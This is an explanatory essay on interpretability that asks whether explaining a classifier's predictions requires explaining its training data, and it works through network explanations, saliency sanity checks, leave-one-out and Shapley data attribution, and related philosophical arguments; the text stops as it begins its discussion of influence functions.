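# Does explaining a classifier require explaining its training data?

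## Classifiers, training data and two kinds of explanation

A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input to one of several classes. Hospitals use classifiers to read X-rays, and lenders use them to sort borrowers by risk. Many are neural networks, which compute their output through long chains of simple arithmetic involving a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets those numbers by working through examples, such as photographs that people have labelled. To explain why a classifier gave a particular answer, researchers can therefore examine the trained network or the examples used to train it. They disagree about whether explaining the network alone is enough.

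A network explanation accounts for a prediction in terms of the input, the network's design and its trained parameters, all of which stay fixed. A data explanation accounts for a prediction, or a whole model, in terms of the examples the model learned from.

### How training sets the weights

We can write the classifier as f(x; w), where x is the input, such as the brightness and colour of every pixel in a photograph. The architecture f is the network's design before training, which consists of its layers, its connections and its activation functions (the simple rules by which units turn their total input into an output). The weights w, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training, and the same architecture with different weights is a different classifier. For each input, the network produces one score per class. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities, and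 the class with the highest probability is the prediction.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. That is zero when the classifier is certain and right, and it grows without limit as the probability of the correct label shrinks towards zero. Averaged over n examples, each an input xᵢ with its label yᵢ, the loss is

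L(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; w)

For any one weight, it is possible to calculate how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The list of these slopes, one per weight, is the gradient, ∇L(w). Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope, recalculates the slopes, and repeats, often many thousands of times:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

The step size η is the learning rate. It belongs to the training procedure, along with the choice of loss, the update rule and the number of passes through the data. Chance comes in too, because the weights usually start at random values and the examples arrive in a shuffled order. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices. Training as a whole is then a map T from four things to the weights:

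w = T(data, architecture, training procedure, seed)

*Influential Instances*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, similarly describes a learner as a function that takes in training data and returns a model. Most interpretation methods treat the returned model as given. The chapter examines how the model changes when the data change.

### A husky in the snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built a faulty classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then trained a simple model (a logistic regression) on features from an early layer of Inception, an image network that Google had already trained. On 60 further photographs, the classifier returned "wolf" wherever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom of the picture,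 and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose. A husky in a snowy garden would therefore be labelled "wolf". The case illustrates the problem, but because the failure was staged and had one known cause, it is not evidence about how often real classifiers fail this way or how hard the cause would be to find.

Snow here is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in the cases that matter. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give the example of a highway behind a car and point out that nothing in ordinary training stops a model from relying on such a cue. Models also pick up cues that nobody planted. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

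A toy version with invented numbers shows how the snow gets into the weights. Give the classifier just two features. Snow is +1 if there is snow on the ground and −1 if there is none; face is +1 if the animal's face looks like a wolf's and −1 if it looks like a husky's. In the training photographs snow matches the label every time. Face is harder to judge, and matches for three wolves in four and three huskies in four. The classifier adds up

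w_snow × snow + w_face × face

and predicts "wolf" if the total is positive. (The logistic function turns the total into a probability.) Both weights start at zero, so every photograph gets a probability of one half and the average loss is 0.69. The slope of the loss works out at −0.5 for the snow weight and −0.25 for the face weight. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 therefore sets the snow weight to 0.5 and the face weight to 0.25, and the average loss falls to 0.43. By the only measure that training uses, this is progress. But for a husky in the snow the total is now 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the prediction is "wolf".

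If half the photographs of each species had shown snow, the slope for the snow weight would have been zero at that step. The total would have been −0.25, and the classifier would have predicted "husky".

### What there is to explain

"Explaining the model" can mean several things. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, asked whether interpretability applies to features, parameters, models or training algorithms, and complained that few papers using the word make clear what it means. In the husky example, three things one might explain are worth distinguishing: the architecture before training, the trained network, and the process that led from one to the other.

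The architecture alone explains more than one might expect. Most classic image networks are convolutional, meaning they slide the same small filters across the whole picture, which makes them sensitive to edges even before training. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the pixels behind a prediction. They ran each method on a trained network, then replaced the trained weights with random numbers and ran it again. The maps from one widely used method, Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed, and they looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. So a map that looks like an explanation of a trained network can depend on little more than the photograph and the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues would use such maps only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough. Explaining why the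 classifier labelled the husky "wolf" rather than "husky" is not such a task, because the same architecture, trained on better photographs, could have labelled the animal correctly.

Explaining the trained network means holding its weights fixed and asking how a particular input led to a particular output. In the toy case, the whole explanation is that snow contributed +0.5 and the face contributed −0.25, so the sum was positive.

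Explaining the process means explaining how training led to those weights. The snow weight is 0.5 because every wolf photograph had snow in it and no husky photograph did. In *Position*, a paper on the science of training, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between asking why a model gave a certain output on a certain input and asking why it developed that behaviour.

The data are only one of the four things that go into T, so a data explanation only partly accounts for training. For some models the other three hardly matter. Lipton notes that training provably converges to a unique solution for linear models, but deep networks have no such guarantee. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, add that two networks can do equally well on the same training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so behave differently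 on new inputs such as the husky photograph.

The dispute over training data is mostly about whether explaining a trained network also requires explaining the process that produced it. Those who think it does argue that describing the weights doesn't explain why they have the values they do. Their opponents reply that the weights already contain whatever the data contributed.

### Explanations of the network

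Input attribution gives each part of the input a score for its effect on the output. LIME, a method introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, hides different patches of a photograph, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The model's coefficients are the scores. In the husky photograph, the high scores fall on the snow. The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow or background as a likely cue rose from 12 to 25. The sample is small, and snow is easy to recognise once it is highlighted.

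A larger experiment of the same kind supports the basic result. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird in a training set onto sky and every dog onto bamboo forest. The resulting classifier scored 97% at telling sky from bamboo with no animal in the picture, so it had learned the backgrounds. They then compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with a map of where the relevance ought to lie, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98. This comparison was lenient because the target map already took into account how each method scored an empty background. Against a plain mask of the background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two below 0.08.

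Concept probes test for a concept that the analyst has chosen in advance. Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect photographs that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random photographs. They run both sets through the network and record the activations (the intermediate numbers) at one layer. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, which gives a direction that represents the concept, and measure whether moving along that direction raises the score of a given class. In the husky classifier, moving along the direction for snow should raise the score for "wolf", but the analyst would find this only by thinking to test snow. The result also depends on which photographs the analyst collected, so *α-TCAV* (2026) treats the direction as a random quantity and warns that the usual score can vary a good deal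 from one sample to another.

Circuit analysis starts from the network's parts. It is a form of reverse engineering, which Sharkey and colleagues describe as breaking a network into components, forming a hypothesis about what each one does, and testing the hypothesis. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out some task. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, gives a small example of the first steps. Sharma trained a classifier on photographs of aircraft, then trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the classifier's activations as combinations of a few features at a time. Several of the features matched recognisable parts of aircraft. To test whether a feature mattered, Sharma suppressed it and measured the change in the class scores. Some features responded to several unrelated things, and the method located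 features only coarsely in the picture. For the husky, an analyst would hope to find a feature that responds to bright ground and raises the "wolf" score, and to see the prediction change to "husky" when that feature is switched off.

### Explanations from the data

These methods are more closely related to data explanations than they look. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers in the three fields in their title use largely the same techniques. The simplest is to change something and see what happens to the output. Depending on the field, a researcher might hide a patch of the photograph, switch off a component or remove a training example.

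One kind of data explanation shows training examples similar to the input. Lipton describes the usual method, which is to run the new input through the network and find the training examples whose activations in a hidden layer are closest to the input's. A doctor told that a classifier had called a tumour malignant might then see the earlier tumours that most resembled it. For the husky, the nearest training photographs would probably be wolves in snow, and a person looking at five of them might well notice the snow. However, resemblance doesn't prove cause, because a training photograph can be close to the husky without having had much effect on the weights.

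Data attribution attempts to measure the cause by giving each training example a score for its effect on a chosen model behaviour, here the "wolf" score of one photograph. The most direct score is the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in that behaviour when the model is retrained without the example. *Influential Instances* compares this to asking ten people in the street for their income and checking how much the average changes when one of them is left out. Retraining is slow, so researchers often estimate the effect instead, for example with influence functions, which are formulas that don't require retraining. The documentation of quanda, a software package for evaluating attribution methods, lists other families, including methods that track how much each example reduced the loss during training.

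In the toy case, the photographs of wolves in snow do not get the high scores one would expect, at least for their effect on the snow weight. If a single wolf photograph is removed, snow still matches every remaining label, so the first step of training still sets the snow weight to exactly 0.5. No single photograph is needed to produce the error, which comes from all of them together. Zhang and colleagues note this weakness of leave-one-out scores, which overlook interactions between examples, and describe methods that remove whole groups instead.

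Explaining the classifier by its training data also requires deciding which data to count. The 20 photographs determined the weights of the logistic regression, but its features came from Inception, which Google had trained on a separate collection. An attribution over the 20 photographs would leave that collection out.

Documentation of a whole dataset records where the examples came from, how people chose and labelled them, and what they contain. It does not start from a prediction. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the most widely used version of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs from the web, as 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories. Those totals don't show whether the wolves in the photographs stand in snow. A record of each photograph's background would let a reader spot the wolf problem before training began, but its compiler would have to think of including backgrounds.

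## The argument that explaining the network leaves out the data

LIME and most other early methods for explaining a prediction start from a finished model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, pointed out that such methods explain predictions "in terms of the model" and asked how we can explain where the model came from. They proposed tracing a prediction back through the learning algorithm to the training examples, since the model's weights derive from them. This means asking what the classifier would have predicted if one example had been missing or slightly different.

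Koh and Liang offered a tool and did not claim that an explanation without it was defective. Some later writers come closer to claiming that. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote a 2015 remark by Chris Olah, an early researcher on circuits, that understanding a model has to imply understanding the data it works on. They hold that patterns in the data shape the structures inside a network, that these structures determine how it behaves on new inputs, and that anyone who wants assurance about that behaviour needs to understand the whole chain. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) lists training-data attribution, along with input attribution and concept attribution, among its requirements for an interpretable model.

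Naomi Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) is named for the fault of studying only a model's final state and ignoring how it developed. Saphra's remedy is to save copies of the network at several points during training and repeat the analysis on each. She is calling for researchers to study the network's history, of which the data are only one part, and they could follow her remedy without opening the dataset.

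### The premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. A trained classifier is a function of its data and its model.
2. An explanation that holds one of these fixed does not show what it contributed.
3. Interpretability should show why the classifier behaves as it does.
4. So interpretability must explain the data as well as the model.

The argument's first problem is that "model" in premise 1 is ambiguous. If it means the architecture and the training procedure, the premise is nearly true. *Datamodels* (2022) starts from the same idea, that a learning algorithm turns a training set into a trained model, and so studies how the prediction on a chosen input varies with the training set. But the premise leaves out the random seed, which can matter a good deal. Saphra describes training text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds and finding that they fell into distinct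 clusters, which behaved differently on new inputs. The data doesn't explain why two of these runs landed in different clusters.

If "model" means the trained network, premise 1 is false, because the trained network already includes the effects of its training data. Network explanations explain this trained network. An analyst who inspects the husky classifier's snow weight is looking at something the photographs produced. The argument sounds strongest when the two meanings of "model" are confused, so that studying the trained network seems to mean studying the architecture and ignoring the data.

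Premise 2 is common sense about experiments. If every photograph in a collection was taken at noon, nobody can learn from the collection how the time of day affects a photograph. But the premise applies equally to data explanations. A leave-one-out score compares two classifiers with the same architecture and training procedure, so it can't show what the architecture or the procedure contributed.

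The word "contributed" also wrongly suggests that the data and the rest of training each supply a share. After one step of training in the toy case, the snow weight was 0.5, the product of a learning rate of 1 and a slope of 0.5 that came from the photographs. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would have been 0.05. Because the weight is a product, no particular share of it is due to the data, just as no particular share of a rectangle's area is due to its width. The claim that a network explanation leaves out "half" of the story is therefore a figure of speech.

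Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a less trivial case of this mixing, from a mathematical account of learning called singular learning theory. Suppose the training set contains a few huskies in snow, so that going by the animal's face fits the labels better than going by the ground. Suppose also that going by the ground is simpler. Let a be the amount by which the face solution has the lower average loss, and c the amount by which it is more complex, on a scale that the theory defines. For a Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it accounts for the data, the simple solution is the more probable one roughly as long as

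n / log n < c / a

where n is the number of training examples. With invented values of a = 0.1 and c = 10, the right-hand side is 100, and the snow solution wins up to about 650 photographs. Beyond that the face solution takes over, although the proportion of huskies in snow has stayed the same throughout. So even a perfect description of what the photographs show would not explain why the classifier went by snow. One would also need to know how many there were and how complex the alternative was for this architecture. The theorem is about Bayesian learning and not gradient descent, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which transformers (the networks behind most language models) approached a simpler solution during training before settling on a more complex one.

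Premise 3 remains, and whether interpretability should show why a classifier behaves as it does depends on who is asking. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, define a system's opacity relative to what a particular person needs to know about it. Someone refused a loan and an engineer who will retrain the lender's classifier would both say they were asking why. The applicant mostly wants to know which changes to the application would have produced a different decision, and the fixed network can supply that. The engineer, however, has to know where the classifier's behavior came from.

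### The objection from fixed weights

Suppose training is over. The classifier computes f(x; w), and the training set does not appear in that expression. Someone could delete every photograph and the husky in the snow would still come out as "wolf", with exactly the same probability. The data did have an effect, but only by this route:

data → weights → prediction

Someone who knows the weights and the input learns nothing more about the output from the training data. Any feature of the data that affected the weights will show up in a full account of them, and a feature that didn't affect them made no difference to the prediction. A complete explanation of the network therefore omits no cause that is still at work when the classifier produces the output. In the toy case, that explanation is just the two contributions and their sum, and it is hard to say what is missing from it.

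Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take a very similar view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that the reason a model makes a prediction is contained in its internal mechanisms. If we instead treat the network as an oracle, they say, knowing its training or track record gives us only extrinsic grounds for believing its outputs. They also stress that researchers know every weight, can compute the output for any input, and can intervene anywhere in the network as precisely as they like, which no biologist can do with an animal.

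The objection is correct about a single output, and none of the replies to it changes that. But data that act only through the weights are still an earlier cause of the prediction. Suppose a woman eats at a restaurant and gets a fever because bacteria from the meal are multiplying in her gut. Her doctor can treat her without knowing where she ate, because the restaurant makes no further difference given the state of her gut. The restaurant still made her ill, though, and a health inspector who wants to prevent the next case needs its name.

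The other weakness is the word "complete". Nobody has a complete explanation of a large network, and there are reasons to doubt that the usual methods lead to a single one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which several incompatible explanations fit the same behaviour equally well. One cause is redundancy. A network may contain two pathways that are each sufficient for the output, so an analyst can give a convincing account of either. Facts about training might help researchers choose between rival accounts of the same weights. That would make the data useful for explaining the network, without showing that the weights lack anything.

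### How, and why this rather than that

The main reply to the objection is that "how does the network compute this?" and "why does it compute this rather than that?" are different questions. Philosophers call an answer to the second a contrastive explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists contrastive explanation separately from mechanistic explanation, which shows how a system's organised parts produce a result.

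The reply needs care, because many contrasts can be explained without the data. The toy classifier answered "wolf" rather than "husky" because the snow outweighed the face. On bare ground the total would have been −0.5 − 0.25 = −0.75, and the classifier would have answered "husky". This is a good contrastive explanation, and it relies only on the two weights.

Kästner and Crook describe a real case of the same kind. CLIP is an image model that learned to match pictures from the internet with the text that accompanied them. Researchers found that sticking a paper label reading "phone" on an apple made CLIP classify the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the important region did not explain why CLIP relied on it rather than on the fruit. The researchers then found units inside the network that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, and after that the mistake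 was easy to explain and to predict. They answered a "why" question by looking harder at the network. (Why CLIP has such units is a further question, and there its training on pictures paired with text is an obvious place to look.)

The training data become relevant when we contrast classifiers rather than inputs, as when we ask why the snow weight is 0.5 rather than 0. Inspecting the weights can't answer that question. The weight isn't 0 because snow always matched the label in the training photographs. The reply therefore establishes that network explanations can't answer one question about the classifier, but not that everyone who asks why a husky was classified as "wolf" is asking that question.

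Ayonrinde and Jaburi may need the training data more than their account of reasons suggests. They write that we want to explain how a network generalises, by which they mean how it uses regularities in the training data to handle unseen cases. That description already mentions the training data. If a classifier labels a husky in the snow a wolf, it may be extending a pattern to a new case or reproducing a wrong label from its training set. We have to know what was in the training set to tell which.

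### Cuckoos

Biologists have long worked with a similar division. The immediate explanation for why a small bird feeds a cuckoo chick is that the chick's open beak and begging calls trigger the bird's feeding behaviour. The historical explanation is that cuckoos whose eggs and chicks got past their hosts left more offspring. Both explanations are true, and having one doesn't make the other unnecessary.

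Saphra begins with the example of birds that raise cuckoo chicks. For centuries, Europeans saw such a bird as a gracious host, honoured by the chance to show Christian hospitality. Evolutionary history showed that the bird was being tricked. An anatomist could have traced every nerve involved in feeding the chick without discovering this. Saphra thinks that explanations of trained networks risk the same kind of mistake, and that without knowing how a system developed, it is difficult to tell "a pleasing story from a useful analysis". A pattern inside a network might be left over from an earlier stage and no longer do anything, like the human tailbone, or it might be a side effect of training that never did anything.

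Switching the component off to see whether the output changes may not settle such cases. Saphra argues that this puts the network into conditions it never met in training, where it may behave erratically. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that other pathways sometimes compensate for the missing component, so the output stays the same even though the component was in use. These are serious difficulties for researchers trying to read a network, but they don't show that the weights are missing something.

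Saphra also acknowledges that gradient descent is not literally evolution and that some claims need no history. Even ancient people could see the purpose of many organs, since "eyes see, hearts pump blood, and brains are refrigerators". The last example is a joke, but Aristotle did think that the brain cooled the blood. Historical explanations are easier to test for networks than for birds, because researchers can retrain a small classifier without one photograph but cannot rerun the cuckoo's evolution without one ancestor.

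### Four awkward classifiers

The argument assumes that a classifier has training data and a separate trained network, but some classifiers don't.

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores all its training examples and gives a new photograph the label of the most similar stored one. The stored data play the role of a network's weights, so an explanation of the trained model can't leave out the data. For example, the husky was labelled "wolf" because the closest stored photograph was of a wolf. But the stored photographs don't fully explain the result, because the classifier's design also includes a measure of similarity, and a different measure could pick out a different photograph. Leave-one-out effects can miss the cause here too if the training set contains two almost identical wolf photographs, since removing either one leaves the other to produce the same label.

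Two networks trained on different data can be identical. After one training step in the toy case, each weight depends on the photographs only through an average, so many training sets give the same weights. Suppose the feature labelled "snow" measures bright ground. One team photographs its wolves in snow, another photographs its wolves on white sand, and both photograph their huskies on grass. If the faces match equally often in both sets, the two classifiers have identical weights and will classify every photograph the same way.

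This is the hardest case for the claim that understanding a classifier requires understanding its data. On that view, someone who knew everything about the first team's classifier would still not understand the second team's, although the two compute the same function with the same numbers. The different training histories do affect our reasons for trusting the output. Only the first team's classifier was trained on snow, so good results on that team's own photographs are direct evidence of how it does in snow. The second team has no such evidence.

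The histories might also affect what the feature means. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the part of the network that carries it, from its content, the thing in the world it represents. The two classifiers have the same vehicle. Whether one represents snow and the other sand depends on what determines content, which they list among the questions philosophy could help answer. If the answer includes the system's history, then an explanation of the network that uses the word "snow" relies partly on facts about the training data.

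An engineer could also type the weights 0.5 and 0.25 into the formula by hand. Premise 1 then fails, because there are no training data. We can still ask why the weights are 0.5 and 0.25, but the answer will be about what the engineer believed about wolves. So the historical question is about whatever set the weights. The argument works for trained networks only because the data largely set their weights.

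The last case is a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after the labels have been randomly shuffled. The network can match nearly all of these labels only by memorising them. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and a random choice among ten labels takes about 3.3 bits to record, so the weights must hold close to 200,000 bits of arbitrary information. No description of these labels is shorter than the list itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who tie understanding to compression, note that models trained on randomised data may memorise but never learn to generalise.

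The fixed-weights objection is right that the weights contain that list. But the obvious way to recover it is to run the training images through the network and record the outputs, which requires having the images. So the weights can contain everything the data contributed even when nobody can recover that contribution from the weights alone.

### The label-shuffling test

Adebayo and colleagues turned this last case into a test of network explanations. In one experiment they replaced trained weights with random numbers, and in another they tested whether an explanation changes when the training data do. They argued that if a map looks the same after a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain anything about the relation between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

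They used MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of small pictures of clothing. For each, they trained one network on the true labels and another of the same architecture on randomly permuted labels. They trained the second network until it scored above 95% on its training set, but it did no better than guessing on new pictures. They then ran each explanation method on both networks with the same test pictures. They compared the resulting maps by eye and by rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance.

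| Method | How it scores a pixel | What shuffling the labels did to the map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How steeply the class score changes with the pixel | Changed it substantially |
| SmoothGrad | The average gradient over noisy copies of the picture | Changed it substantially |
| GradCAM | Gradients at the last convolutional layer, which give a coarse map | Changed it and made it more disconnected |
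| Guided Backpropagation | The gradient, dropping negative values on the way back through the network | Changed it, but most of the digit still had positive relevance |
| Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's value, or a refinement of that | Changed many signs, but left the digit's shape clearly visible |

Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could easily mistake the maps in the last row for legitimate explanations, although they came from a network that had learned nothing about digits. The background pixels of an MNIST picture are zero, so multiplying by the picture makes the background zero and the digit stands out whatever the network has learned.

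Mucsányi and colleagues draw a harsher lesson in their textbook, where they count Integrated Gradients and gradient × input as failures and call any method that multiplies the map by the input strange. They also notice that this conflicts with completeness, a respected theoretical requirement that the pixel scores add up to the output. The conflict is awkward because the toy classifier's explanation, +0.5 for snow and −0.25 for the face, is exactly weight times input, and the two scores add up to the output. For a linear classifier, these scores correctly show how much each input contributes. A dark pixel that contributes nothing should get a score of zero, and a map can look the same for two networks partly because the picture is the same.

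Later researchers adopted the test as a routine check. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both randomisation tests to networks that locate objects in a scene, and *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) reports that its new method passes the label-shuffling test. The survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) calls the label-shuffling test extremely time-consuming, because a network takes a long time to memorise random labels and needs specially chosen training settings to do it.

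Published criticism has mostly targeted the companion test with random weights, but some of it also applies to the label-shuffling test. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of pictures biased the results. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a sensible map for almost any network will highlight the digit. They built tasks in which the right answer lies in only part of the picture. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label was always that of the object from one particular group. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. Adebayo and colleagues ran the label-shuffling test on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, where the same criticism should apply, because a network that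 has memorised random labels still has to use the digit or clothing item to distinguish one picture from another.

Passing the test is not strong evidence on its own either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that uninformative maps can score very well on tests that randomise weights, and concludes that these tests are a poor way to rank methods. Shuffling labels has the same weakness, because a method that returned fresh random noise every time would produce different maps for the two networks and pass.

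Newer methods have similar problems. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had another language model describe what each feature responded to, and scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random models, and the gap was narrower in the larger ones. But in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random ones they still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues found this difference, which the standard scores had missed, by measuring the network in a better way, and they didn't need to explain the data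 to do it.

The label-shuffling test provides evidence for both sides of the dispute. The gradient map passes the test without access to any training labels, which supports the view that a good method can detect the effect of the data in the weights. But the test detects that effect by comparing two networks whose training sets the experimenters already know. Someone with only the network trained on shuffled labels and its map would see an odd pattern of pixels and have no obvious way to infer that the labels were random.

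### Necessary, useful, or an answer to something else

Three different conclusions are on offer, and they need different support.

The strongest claim is that data explanations are necessary. The fixed-weights objection and the identical networks count decisively against this claim when the aim is to explain a single output. When the aim is to explain why a trained classifier has the weights it has, the claim is true almost by definition, since the data helped set those weights. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues defend a necessity claim for a more specific purpose, aligning AI systems, which means getting them to do what people intend. Developers do this largely by choosing what the systems learn from, so on this view they need to know how data turn into behaviour. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that trial and error may be enough, since machine learning has come this far with almost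 no theory of that link. They respond that steam engines also began with tinkering, but engineers needed thermodynamics once they pushed the engines to extreme pressures. That is a reasonable guess about where the technology is going, but an analogy can't show that understanding is indispensable.

A weaker conclusion is that data explanations are useful. Saphra claims no more than this for the study of training, which she proposes as a supplement to existing methods. Data explanations can be useful even if the weights lack nothing, provided that people can't read everything in the weights, as with the memorised labels, or that knowing the data helps them choose between rival accounts of the same network. Their usefulness also depends on empirical facts, such as how accurately anyone can measure the effect of a training example, and whether doing so helps people find faults they would otherwise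 miss.

The most modest view is that data explanations only answer a different question. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, describe data attribution as a form of explanation grounded in data, unlike approaches that try to understand a model's internal workings. This view fits the replies about contrasts and cuckoos well, but it gives up the original complaint. If the origin of the weights is a separate question, a network explanation is not defective for leaving it unanswered.

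## How a prediction is traced to training examples

To explain a prediction by the training data, researchers must first define what it means for a single example to matter. The two standard definitions can disagree completely, even for a classifier with three training examples. Both require too much retraining to apply directly to a large network, so most methods in use are estimates or substitutes.

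### Removing one example

The leave-one-out effect compares two training runs. Write z for a training example (an input with its label), z′ for the test example, whose prediction we want to explain, and ℓ(z′, w) for the loss on z′ of a classifier with weights w. Training on all n examples gives the weights w, and training again without example i gives w₋ᵢ. The leave-one-out effect of example i is

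ℓ(z′, w₋ᵢ) − ℓ(z′, w)

If this value is positive, the classifier does worse on z′ without example i. The label in z′ doesn't have to be the correct one. For the husky that the classifier labelled "wolf", an analyst can use "wolf" as the label and find which training photographs led the classifier towards that answer.

In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) trace leave-one-out retraining, which measures an example's influence by removing it and training again, to statisticians who wanted to know whether one odd data point was distorting a regression. They consider simplicity its greatest strength, since a layperson can understand it and it applies to any kind of classifier. But scoring all n examples in a dataset takes n + 1 training runs, or 1,281,168 for the standard version of ImageNet. Each run also needs repeating, because training is partly random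 and the random variation can easily be larger than the effect of one photograph.

Duplicates are the other problem, as the two almost identical wolf photographs showed. Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier stores two identical photographs of a cat and one of a dog. A new photograph of a cat is closest to the stored cats, so the classifier answers "cat". Removing one cat photograph doesn't change the answer, because the other is just as close. Removing the dog photograph doesn't change it either. All three photographs therefore have a leave-one-out effect of zero, even though removing both cat photographs would change the answer to "dog".

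### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value avoids this result. It comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides what a group of players earns together. Here the players are training examples, and the earnings are a score for how well the trained classifier does. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, describe it as follows. The examples join the training set one at a time in a random order, and each receives the change in the score that it brings on arrival. The Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders:

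φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)]

The sum runs over all n! orders. Pᵢ is the set of examples that arrive before example i, and v(S) is the score of a classifier trained on the set S alone.

For the cats and the dog, the score is 1 if the classifier labels the new photograph correctly and 0 if it does not, and an empty training set scores 0. The first cat added raises the score from 0 to 1, whether or not the dog is already in the training set. The other cat and the dog add nothing. Each cat is added before the other in three of the six orders, so the Shapley value is 1/2 for each cat and 0 for the dog.

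These numbers depend on how we score the empty set. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, argue that a classifier without data should get the score of a random guess, which is 1/2 when there are two classes. The cats then get 1/3 each and the dog gets −1/6, because adding the dog first replaces a guess with a wrong answer. Whether the dog counts as irrelevant or harmful therefore depends on the score we choose for a classifier that nobody would use.

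Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, argue that the Shapley value is the only fair way to value data. They set three conditions. An example that never changes the score, whatever else is in the training set, should get zero. Two examples that always have the same effect should get the same value. And an example's value for two test inputs together should be the sum of its values for each. Ghorbani and Zou are mistaken in saying that leave-one-out scores fail these conditions. Hammoudeh and Lowd list leave-one-out among the measures that satisfy all three, and the zeros for the cats and the dog are consistent with them. Those zeros violate a fourth condition, which Jia and colleagues call group rationality and which requires the values of all the examples to add up to the score of the full training set.

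Whether that condition matters depends on the purpose. Jia and colleagues were designing a market in which the buyer of a trained model pays the people who supplied its data. Paying by leave-one-out effects would give nothing to the owners of the two cat photographs, which seems unfair when the classifier would fail if both were removed. But someone deciding whether to delete one photograph wants to know what the deletion would change. The leave-one-out effect of zero is the right answer to that question, while a Shapley value of 1/2 doesn't describe the result of any deletion.

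The Shapley value also takes far more computation. The husky classifier's 20 training photographs have 2²⁰ subsets, so exact values would take about a million training runs. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders of the examples. For each order, they add the examples one by one, retrain each time, and stop once further examples hardly change the score. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, this usually takes about n orders for n examples, or n² training runs.

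Nearest-neighbour classifiers are a fortunate exception. Jia and colleagues found that sorting the examples by distance from the test input is nearly all the work. With a single nearest neighbour, the farthest example gets 1/n if its label is correct and 0 otherwise. Working inwards, the value of the i-th nearest example is

φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + (mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁)/i

where m is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The dog gets 0, the second cat gets 0 + 1/2, and the first cat gets 1/2 + 0. Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on as many as 10 million examples.

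### Estimating a removal without retraining

Influence functions estimate leave-one-out effects from a single trained model. They do this by calculating the effect of a tiny change in how much an example counts, instead of removing it entirely. Statisticians developed them decades ago, and Koh and Liang found ways to compute them for neural networks.

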